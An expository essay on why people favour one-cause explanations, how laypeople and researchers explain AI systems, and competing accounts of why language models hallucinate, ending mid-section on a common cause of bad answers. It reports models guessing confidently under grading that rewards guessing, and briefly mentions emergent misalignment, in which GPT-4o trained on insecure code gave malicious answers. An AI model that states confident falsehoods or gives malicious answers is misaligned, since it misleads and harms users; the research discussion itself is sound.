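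The researchers chose 40 fairly unfamiliar topics from politics, health, technology, celebrity news and the paranormal. For each, they wrote a conspiracy theory and a factual explanation of about the same length. One topic was Project Moon Dust, a real U.S. Air Force project. In the conspiracy theory, its purpose was to recover crashed alien spacecraft, while in the factual explanation it recovered Soviet satellites and rocket debris.

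The 400 American participants each read 20 explanations, either all conspiracy theories or all factual ones. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each explained about its topic (explanatory scope), how well newly learned facts would fit it (which the researchers call latent scope) and how much they believed it.

| Measure | Conspiracy theories | Factual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory scope | 32.3 | 45.3 |
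| Latent scope | 35.1 | 55.5 |
| Belief | 26.4 | 57.2 |
| Correlation of explanatory scope with belief | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of latent scope with belief | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Participants rated conspiracy theories as narrower in both kinds of scope on all five topics. But Marsh and Kleinberg did not specifically recruit believers, so the averages mostly reflect skeptics' views. Participants who found the conspiracy theories more believable tended to rate both kinds of scope higher. The researchers predict that someone who believes a conspiracy theory over the factual account will see it as broader, but they have not tested this.

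The correlations compare participants rather than theories, so they don't show that a person believes the broader of two theories. They could arise partly because some people give higher numbers to everything. They also don't show whether seeing a theory as broad makes people believe it or believing it makes them see it as broad.

The correlation between latent scope and belief doesn't necessarily contradict the latent scope bias, because the researchers measured something different. In the Harry Potter puzzles, the broad spell predicted a particular symptom, so finding that the victim didn't have it would have ruled the spell out. A theory can fit new facts well without making any such prediction. For example, a theory in which the conspirators destroy evidence fits both the discovery of a document and the failure to find one. People who already believe an explanation should also expect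 new facts to fit it, so the question about latent scope may partly measure belief.

Conspiracy theories are also poor examples of simple explanations, at least in people's judgment. In *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories*, Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg (2022) had 192 people rate explanations of ten topics, including the death of Princess Diana. On average, people rated the complexity of conspiracy theories at 45.7 out of 100 and that of factual explanations at 41.1. People who thought the conspiracy theories were more complex tended to believe them more, with a correlation of 0.45. For factual explanations, the correlation was −0.13 and not significant. In a second experiment, the researchers invented conspiracy theories with the same number of parts as the factual explanations, and people still rated the conspiracy theories as more complex.

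People therefore don't rate an explanation's complexity by counting its causes. In the conspiracy theory about Diana, the British state killed her to prevent a marriage. In the factual explanation, the crash was caused by photographers pursuing her car and a driver impaired by alcohol and prescription drugs. The conspiracy theory may well have fewer root causes.

*From Probability to Consilience* distinguishes parsimony, which can mean having few causes, from unification, which means connecting the facts to each other. A theory can be unified but elaborate, with many relations behind everything it explains. Believers could therefore value conspiracy theories for connecting facts, and if they do, their belief is not evidence that they prefer fewer causes.

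### Scientists' first explanations

Scientists are also drawn to convenient causes, at least when they explain something unfamiliar. *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted* (Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian, 2025) examines the inherence bias, a tendency to explain things by their own features rather than by their context or their relations to other things. For example, someone might say that a stone falls because it is heavy, without considering that the Earth and the stone attract each other.

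The researchers analyzed major changes in how Western science explained phenomena. The first explanations systematically favored inherent properties, and later ones included outside factors more consistently. Outside factors may have been harder to detect with early instruments, which could also account for this pattern. But the researchers also ran seven experiments with 1,673 adults and children who were not scientists, and two with 275 scientists. Even leading scientists gave inherent properties too much weight and outside factors too little, compared with what science has established.

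Before collecting data for *The Inherence Bias in Scientific Explanation*, Horne, Kobas and Cimpian (2023) registered a plan to ask chemists, biologists and neuroscientists about astrophysics, a subject outside their specialties. The results are therefore better evidence about scientists' first guesses than about theories they have tested. *Expertise mitigates the inherence bias in everyday explanations* (Kobas, Tworek and Cimpian, 2023) reports that knowing the subject also seems to reduce the bias.

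The inherence bias concerns where people look for causes, while the simplicity preference concerns how many causes they accept. "The clock runs slow because its gears are worn" and "the clock runs slow because the room is cold" each name one cause, but only worn gears are inherent to the clock. "The clock runs slow because its gears are worn and its winding mechanism is faulty" names two causes, both inherent. A person could therefore have either tendency without the other, so the finding about scientists doesn't show that they prefer one cause to two.

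The biases could still lead to the same explanation. Horne and colleagues attribute the inherence bias to limits on attention and memory, which lead people to consider too few hypotheses at first. A person who thinks of one inherent cause and stops there ends up with a simple explanation without having rejected a complex one. Most experiments on the simplicity preference can't detect this because they give people both explanations to compare.

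*Illusory Essences*, an article about theories in psychology, makes a similar distinction for essentialism, the belief that members of a category share an underlying nature that causes their properties. An essence is a simple explanation because one hidden cause accounts for many properties. But essentialism also encourages people to assume things about the whole category without evidence. People could therefore assume that an essence's unchecked effects exist, rather than treat them as a reason to doubt the explanation.

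### An inference about vague explanations

These findings suggest that an explanation too vague to make definite predictions may escape the latent scope penalty while keeping the appeal of a single cause, although this is an inference and not an experimental result. A doctor who says "A has caused this" is committed to predicting effect 3, whereas a doctor who says "some underlying condition has caused this" isn't committed to predicting any particular unchecked effect.

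Vagueness should still count against an explanation, because a cause that could produce many outcomes gives less probability to the one that occurred. Suppose a vaguely described condition has the same prior probability as A, but causes each of the three effects independently and only half of the time. Of 100 people with the condition, 25 will have effects 1 and 2. If someone would notice effect 3 in 80 percent of the people who have it, nobody will have noticed it in 15 of those 25.

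| One-cause explanation | Odds against B with C if nobody could notice effect 3 | Odds against B with C if people would notice it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A, which always causes all three effects | 10:9 | 2:9 |
| A vague condition, which causes each effect half of the time | 5:18 | 1:6 |

The probability of the vague explanation falls less when nobody reports effect 3, but it is still lower than A's in both cases. A vague claim may deserve a higher prior because there are more ways for it to be true. In this example, its prior would have to be 0.40 instead of 0.10 to match A's odds of 10:9. Someone who doesn't make this calculation may notice only that the vague explanation has one cause and makes no doubtful predictions.

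One earlier result counts against this inference. In Khemlani and colleagues' experiment about odd events, Natalie dumped maple syrup over her clean laundry, and one explanation was that she is irrational. Raters thought this vague explanation could cause a wider variety of events than any other in the experiment. People may therefore see a vague explanation as broad and rate it lower, although the experiment did not compare definite and vague versions of the same cause. To test the inference, researchers could have people judge three explanations (A, a vague version of A, and B with C) without telling them how common the combination is.

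## How people judge simple and complex explanations of AI systems

Researchers have collected the comparisons people make for themselves and varied how much an explanation of an AI system contains, but no known experiment has asked people to choose between a one-mechanism analogy and a multi-factor account of the same AI behavior. The existing studies therefore offer only indirect evidence about whether people prefer one-cause explanations of AI.

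A direct test would be harder to design than the Zorg problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a correct answer and then drops it when the user objects. One person says the chatbot is autocomplete, which continues a text with likely words. Another agrees that it predicts words, but adds that its developers also trained it on people's ratings, which may have favored answers the raters agreed with. The longer account contains the shorter one, so on the agnostic reading the shorter one can't be less probable. But someone who says the chatbot is "just" autocomplete rules out the other causes, and that claim could easily be less probable than the longer account. An experimenter would have to make clear which claim people were judging and know what causes the behavior.

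Results from Zorg may not apply to AI, because most people have already heard something about AI, whereas they know nothing about Zorg beforehand. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of apps that suggest diagnoses, warns against applying findings about alien diseases to real systems.

### Calculators, brains and search engines

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied what Americans compare AI to. They recruited 12,933 people online between May 2023 and August 2024, surveying about a thousand in each of twelve months. The sample closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. After exclusions, including 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, 11,790 metaphors remained. The researchers sorted about 90 percent of them into 20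 groups, using a clustering program and their own reading. The table shows some of the groups.

| AI is like | Share of metaphors | Change during the study |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, such as a calculator | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Less common |
| An assistant | 8% | More common |
| A robot | 8% | More common |
| A computer | 7% | Less common |
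| A mirror | 4% | Less common |
| A synthesizer, which combines things into something new | 3% | Less common |
| A teacher | 3% | More common |
| A friend | 2% | More common |
| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

None of the 20 groups is about autocomplete, although one participant did describe AI as "a computer predicting the next word."

A metaphor's popularity doesn't show that people chose it because it was simple. The survey asked for one metaphor, so even people who thought that AI's behavior has many causes had to pick a single comparison. The metaphors are also about equally simple, since each compares AI to one thing, so simplicity can't explain why people mentioned tools about 20 times as often as thieves.

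Many of these metaphors don't explain how AI works. "Friend" and "thief" describe how AI treats people, while "search engine," "mirror" and "synthesizer" suggest a process. Those last three are the most like a one-mechanism analogy, and all of them became less common during the study, at least until August 2024. Over the same period, people increasingly compared AI to assistants, teachers and friends.

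Cheng and colleagues also measured how much people trusted AI. Demographics and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups explained another 3 percent, and adding scores for how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem explained 6 percent more. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But people who already trust AI may be more likely to compare it to a brain, and Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show whether the trust or the metaphor came first. They did not measure how simple the metaphors were.

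Metaphors can change opinions on other subjects. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues describe, people who thought of crime as a virus infecting a city supported rehabilitation more than those who thought of it as a beast preying on the city. Both metaphors give crime a single cause, so the difference in support came from what the metaphors imply rather than from the number of causes.

### Explaining an illegal fishing alert

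Researchers who design explanations for AI systems took an early interest in Lombrozo's findings. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites them to suggest that simpler explanations may help establish trust, because people are more likely to understand and accept such explanations. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) warns that a system could persuade people with a simple explanation that is unlikely to be true. It also describes simpler explanations as those with fewer "clauses," but Lombrozo counted causes. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists the preference for a single cause only as a hypothesis, along with the hypothesis that people like several causes when they form a simple chain.

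In the closest experiment to a direct test, people usually preferred explanations with more causes. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, used Consensus, a system that detects events such as illegal fishing. Consensus applies logical rules and is not a language model, and it records every step of its reasoning. The researchers shortened these records by removing one or more of repetition and trivial logical steps, the general rules that connect facts to a conclusion, and background knowledge. Different combinations of these cuts produced explanations of the same conclusion with more or fewer causes.

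The researchers analyzed data from 111 of the 123 people who took part online. Each participant compared up to six pairs of explanations about events at sea or the weather, rating five statements about each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. The explanation with more causes generally received higher ratings. In 10 of the 18 pairs, it scored significantly higher on all five statements.

The extra material did not always help. The longer explanation of a heatwave prediction pointed out that 35 degrees Celsius is greater than 24 and 25 degrees. About 75 percent of the people who judged the value of background knowledge in this kind of comparison said the longer version added nothing helpful. People also found the complete record repetitive and saw little benefit in it. They were more positive about the rules that connect facts to a conclusion. One participant found an explanation of fog "disjointed"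 without those rules. One of five defense experts who did the same task was glad to have the definition of illegal fishing, because illegal fishing need not involve any fish.

This fits the earlier finding by Zemla, Sloman and colleagues that describing mechanisms weakens the preference for fewer causes. But it is not good evidence that people would prefer a multi-factor account of AI to a competing account with one mechanism. Both explanations in each pair came from the same record, so participants never had to decide which was true. Two of the five statements were also about whether the explanation was complete and had enough detail, which favors the longer one almost by definition. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people liked, not whether the explanations helped people make decisions.

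Other studies have produced conflicting results on how much explanation people want. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes earlier work in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes. It also mentions people who felt an event was not fully explained until they had heard all the salient causes, even if some of the added causes were false. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations made 100 participants slower and less satisfied. It also cites a survey that found that such studies often have inconsistent results.

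### Two features or eight

People may like a simple explanation because they can use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway. One model used all eight, while the other used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its price estimate. For ordinary apartments, the researchers used only examples where both models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

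The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those given a model guessed the price it would predict before seeing it. The researchers measured error as the absolute difference between the guess and the model's price. People who saw the two-feature formula had the smallest errors. They could calculate the price by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. People who saw the eight-feature formula had the largest errors, even compared with people who saw no formula.

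Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula gave final estimates about as far from the model's price as people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. They would have done better, on average, by copying the model. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they learned about the model. The researchers then measured how far they moved toward its price:

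|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

For example, someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, for a score of 0.5. Again, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The researchers also tested whether people would catch a model's mistake, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although a one-bedroom apartment has little use for them. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The number of features in the formula did not seem to matter much. In the fourth experiment, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula, which suggests that the numbers had distracted people from the unusual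 number of bathrooms.

These results show an advantage of simple explanations, but they don't show that people prefer them to more accurate ones. The two-feature formula completely and correctly described the model that used it, whereas a one-mechanism analogy for a chatbot may leave out causes that matter. The closest the experiments came to measuring preference was a question about confidence. On a five-point scale, people who saw the two-feature formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model's prices than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. In the second experiment, which used lower prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference.

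### Longer answers and the feeling of understanding

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made answers more convincing, which suggests that people don't simply prefer less. In the study, 179 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers gave no reason and stated only how sure the model was, in about nine words. Others had a short explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115).

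People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But the long explanations did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated how often a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50 percent with guessing. The average was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none, and the evidence was in favor of no real difference.

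This is evidence against a general preference for shorter explanations, but not against a preference for fewer causes, because Steyvers and colleagues did not count causes. The explanations also differed in content, because the models wrote each one separately. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, one short explanation justified the right answer with the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions" (momentum is). The explanations were also all for answers about subjects such as physics or history, whereas an analogy such as autocomplete is meant to explain the AI system itself.

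Readers have some reason to be suspicious of an explanation that needs more premises. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models added more premises when they explained a wrong answer than when they explained the right one. Preferring explanations with fewer premises would therefore have given a reader a useful clue about those models' answers. But a longer explanation doesn't necessarily have more premises, so this result doesn't show that the longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were worse.

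Short explanations can also make people too confident in what they know. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues, without testing this in an experiment, that simplified explanations create this false sense of understanding because they leave out or misrepresent what the system does. People can overestimate their understanding after a detailed explanation too. In the experiments by Liquin and Lombrozo described earlier, satisfaction with an explanation was only weakly related to how much people had learned.

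*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that when users looked for information that an AI explanation did not contain, they often made up plausible assumptions to answer their questions. These assumptions resemble the inferred evidence in Johnson's murder case, but the finding doesn't show that people have a latent scope bias about AI. To test for that, an experimenter would have to offer people rival explanations of the same AI system.

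### When a language model is the judge

Developers also use language models to grade answers, including explanations, so a bias in the grader could affect which explanations people see. No known study has given a language model Lombrozo's choice between one disease and two, or a latent scope problem such as the one about the unseen net.

*BiasScope* (2026), a paper on finding biases in such graders, defines "simplification bias" as favoring simple, intuitive explanations even when a complex one is more accurate. The definition also contrasts simple explanations with detailed ones, so a model could have this bias because it favors familiar ideas or less detail, without favoring fewer causes. The paper also lists a bias toward detailed but irrelevant information and another toward sophisticated language, both of which would often lead a grader to favor the longer answer.

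*The Density of Thought* (2026) reports that ten language models released between 2019 and 2023 increasingly favored dense, grammatically complex text over plainer text, which is a preference about how text is worded rather than how many causes an explanation has. Small models trained on equal amounts of complex and plain text also gave higher probabilities to the complex sentences, so the preference did not come only from complex text being more common in the training data.

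In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked models for hypotheses to explain a set of observations, then scored the hypotheses on whether they were both correct and as simple as possible. The models could handle simple cases but struggled with complicated ones, even with worked examples or extra training on problems with checkable answers. A model that fails to produce the simplest hypothesis might still recognize it in a list, which is a different task.

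Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, come closer to the Zorg problems, because they asked people and four language models to judge causes that share an effect. Suppose that two diseases each affect 10 percent of people, independently, and that each always causes a fever. If nothing else causes fever, 19 percent of people have one. The probability that a feverish patient has the second disease is then

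0.10 / 0.19 ≈ 53%

If a test shows that the patient has the first disease, that disease is enough to explain the fever, and the probability of the second falls back to 10 percent. Someone would be too willing to believe in two causes if they kept it at 53 percent, and too reluctant if they lowered it to zero.

In Dettki and colleagues' tasks, GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, while GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude were often closer to the correct probabilities than people were. This suggests some models can handle probabilities for several causes fairly well, but participants in that study judged one cause at a time and never chose between a one-cause and a two-cause explanation. To test for a simplicity preference, researchers could give a model the Zorg problem with new disease names and new base rates, since the original version, with diseases such as Treda, may be in its training data.

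## One-cause and several-cause accounts of why language models state falsehoods

A preference for one-mechanism analogies misleads people only where accounts with several causes are more accurate, which is not always the case. Researchers have studied hallucinations, the plausible and confident falsehoods that language models sometimes state, closely enough to check which kind of account is more accurate for them. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

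### What autocomplete explains

According to the one-mechanism analogy, the model is autocomplete, so it produces whatever sounds likely. This is a fair description of pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word in huge numbers of texts. A likely continuation of "Adam Kalai was born on" is a date, whether or not it is the right one. The analogy explains why the false answers are fluent and specific, and why they vary, since many dates are about equally likely.

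It also makes a testable prediction. If a model's answers depend on how likely a text is, the model should make more mistakes when the right answer is unlikely text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* by asking what problem the models had been trained to solve. Biologists reason similarly about animals. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year, so we would expect them to remember places well, and they do better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, which rely less on stored seeds.

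The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a message by shifting every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Shifts of 12 and 13 are equally hard to carry out, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The table shows some of GPT-4's other results.

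| Task | What varied | Accuracy when it was common or likely | Accuracy when it was rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | The sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |

This is the best support for the autocomplete account, because a fixed rule determines every correct answer and only training to predict text gives a reason to expect these differences. But the tasks involve following procedures, so they are indirect evidence about false statements of fact. McCoy and colleagues also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They started with text prediction because that phase is much longer, and they did not expect it to explain everything about the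 models.

The effect became smaller but did not disappear when OpenAI trained a model, o1-preview, to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up study of that model. The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as well as from the first letters (99.9 versus 100 percent), though earlier models had done much worse with second letters, the rarer version of the task. The difference between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made some of the tasks harder.

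McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of training a model has had. The single pressure they started from still has a detectable effect, but it no longer predicts the size of the errors by itself. o1-preview dates from 2024, so its percentages can't be used to judge how large the effect is in current models.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, attribute hallucinations to several causes, one of which is that many facts are rare in the training text. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in a large body of text appear exactly once, then about 20 percent of the birthdays in further text of the same kind should be new. A model that states birthdays as often as such text does will therefore often guess birthdays it has never seen.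 There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so nearly all of these guesses will be false. Kalai and colleagues expect such a model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. By contrast, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text.

The researchers also prove a more general result by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them random errors. We can use a language model to sort the pile by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The two kinds of mistake are then related by

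error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.5 percent. If the model misclassifies 10 percent of the statements and δ is close to zero, at least 19 percent of what it writes will be false.

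The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so copied mistakes can't be the only cause of hallucinations. But the proof has less to do with truth than it may seem to. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework this work grew out of defines a fact as a statement that the source documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by letting researchers decide which statements count as errors.

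According to Kalai and colleagues, the argument about rare facts applies to any model fitted to the probabilities of language, whether or not the model works word by word. This distinguishes it from the autocomplete account, though it may look like a mathematical version of that account. People also produce one word at a time, and nobody thinks this explains why they say false things.

Text predictors also make different errors depending on how they work. In the 1980s, many models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't determine whether "was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind," because it doesn't have access to the "She" or "He" that began the sentence. Current models don't have this problem, but they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many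 Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," it answered either two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in steps, spelled out the word and counted one.

### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it state fewer falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, but it has no chance if it says "I don't know." Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave a little.

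A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × L

Guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected scores for answers with a 40 or 80 percent chance of being right.

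| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3, and a later version in *Nature* uses 3.)

The scoring rule can also change which model looks better. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary on OpenAI's website, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. Under the usual rule, o4-mini scores 2 points higher per 100 questions. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini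 would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

### When a model recognizes a name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in 2024, for the causes of its answers. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as a city or a sport. They built a simplified stand-in for the model and traced which features strengthened or weakened others. They then changed the activity of those features in the real model to see if its answers changed as expected.

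They began with Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of," the model continued with "Pickleball," as the autocomplete account predicts. But when they asked what sport he plays in a conversation with the Claude assistant, the model apologized and said it could find no record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that the model declines to answer by default, unless something suppresses that response. In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features is active from the start, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the name is Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball."

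Recognizing a name can do this even when the model lacks the fact. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous colleague of theirs, it declined. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson.

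| Question | Change to the "known answer" features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Turned up | The model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Turned down | The model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Turned up | The model invented an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Turned down | The model eventually declined |

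The Karpathy result is the most useful of these, because the model made the mistake without any interference and the researchers then removed it. The others show that the features can produce or prevent an answer, but not that they usually do. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan, though their account might suggest that it would. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to report successes.

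A separate study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), makes the account more credible. In a model that had only been through pretraining, it found internal patterns that indicate whether the model recognizes an athlete or a film. The same patterns also affected whether the chat version refused to answer, so later training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

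### Where the accounts disagree

These accounts overlap, but their predictions sometimes differ. The table compares their predictions for a finished chatbot, treating each account as the whole explanation.

| Situation | Text prediction alone | Rare facts and grading | Name recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers start to penalize wrong answers | Little change | Fewer guesses | No clear prediction |
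| The name is familiar but the fact is missing | A plausible falsehood | A falsehood if grading rewards guessing | A falsehood |
| The name is unfamiliar and the fact is missing | A plausible falsehood | A falsehood if grading rewards guessing | The model declines |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tried changing the grading rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some versions, they told the model with each question how much credit it would get for declining to answer. The models declined more often when they got more credit for it. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when it was not told the rule and 0.18 when it was. The other three models also scored higher when told the rule.

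However, the models remained overconfident. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

This experiment doesn't clearly separate the accounts. A defender of the autocomplete account could say that "I don't know" is a more likely continuation of a text that warns against wrong answers. The experiment also changed the instructions given to finished models, whereas the claim about grading concerns how developers train and choose models. A better test would be to train two copies of one model in the same way, except that only one copy loses points for wrong answers.

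The same study does show how grading could influence developers. The researchers asked each model a question twice and had it decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for every model but also lowered the share of correct answers, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method, even though it made the model more reliable. When the scoring rule was stated and each wrong answer lost one point, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

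The Karpathy and Batson examples are a better test of whether text prediction is enough to explain false statements. The model could have produced a plausible title for either name, but it did so only for the familiar one. We could still defend the autocomplete account by saying that admissions of ignorance are more likely after an obscure name. But then "it produces what sounds likely" would fit both a false title and a refusal, and like the vague diagnosis discussed earlier, it couldn't fail because it would predict nothing. The version that McCoy and colleagues tested is much better because it specified where the errors should occur.

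The rare-facts account doesn't explain the Karpathy case well either. Kalai and colleagues point out that authors usually publicize their work, so a published paper tends to appear in many places, such as the author's website and other people's references. Their argument about rare facts therefore predicts few false references, yet models have often produced them. The 2026 paper suggests that models may be poor at storing such information. Models may also invent papers because they recognize the author's name, but comparing one famous name with one obscure name can't settle this. Researchers could compare many well-known and little-known authors whose papers appear equally often in the training text. If recognition matters, the model should invent more papers for the well-known authors.

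### Text prediction as a root cause

A defender of the autocomplete account could accept these findings and argue that text prediction ultimately explains them all. The researchers partly agree. Lindsey and colleagues write that hallucination "is rooted in the pre-training objective," and the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues begins its explanation with next-word prediction. If people judge simplicity by root causes, as Pacer and Lombrozo found in their Zorg study, an explanation with many steps can still seem simple because one cause starts them all.

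| Factor | Does text prediction account for it? |
|---|---|
| False guesses about rare facts | Largely, although the gaps in the training text matter too |
| Features that recognize names | Apparently, since Ferrando and colleagues found similar ones after pretraining alone |
| The default toward declining | Not by itself, because developers trained the assistant to avoid guessing |
| Tests that reward guessing | No, because people chose how to score them |
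| Falsehoods in the training text | No, because people wrote them, although text prediction leads a model to repeat them |

So the defender is right about some of the factors, and counting all five as separate causes makes the rival account look more complicated than it is. But the scoring rules and the training to decline are separate root causes, because text prediction can't explain why developers chose them.

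Text prediction also can't explain why the model declined to name a paper by Batson but made one up for Karpathy, because the model had the same pretraining in both cases.

Training on text also does not make false answers unavoidable, because a language model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's summary points out. The 2025 paper describes an extreme case, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know." This system would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

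The account with several causes explains false statements more accurately than the claim that a model is just autocomplete, but the evidence for its parts is uneven. The part about rare facts has a proof under simplified conditions, and Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely support it. Direct interventions support the part about name recognition, but only in a few cases. The claim that grading makes hallucinations persist is reasonable but has the least direct support. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues measured how many of a chatbot's false statements come from each cause.

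### A common cause of many bad answers

In other cases, a single cause explains a lot. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Someone who distrusts simple explanations might suppose that the training taught the model many separate bad habits.

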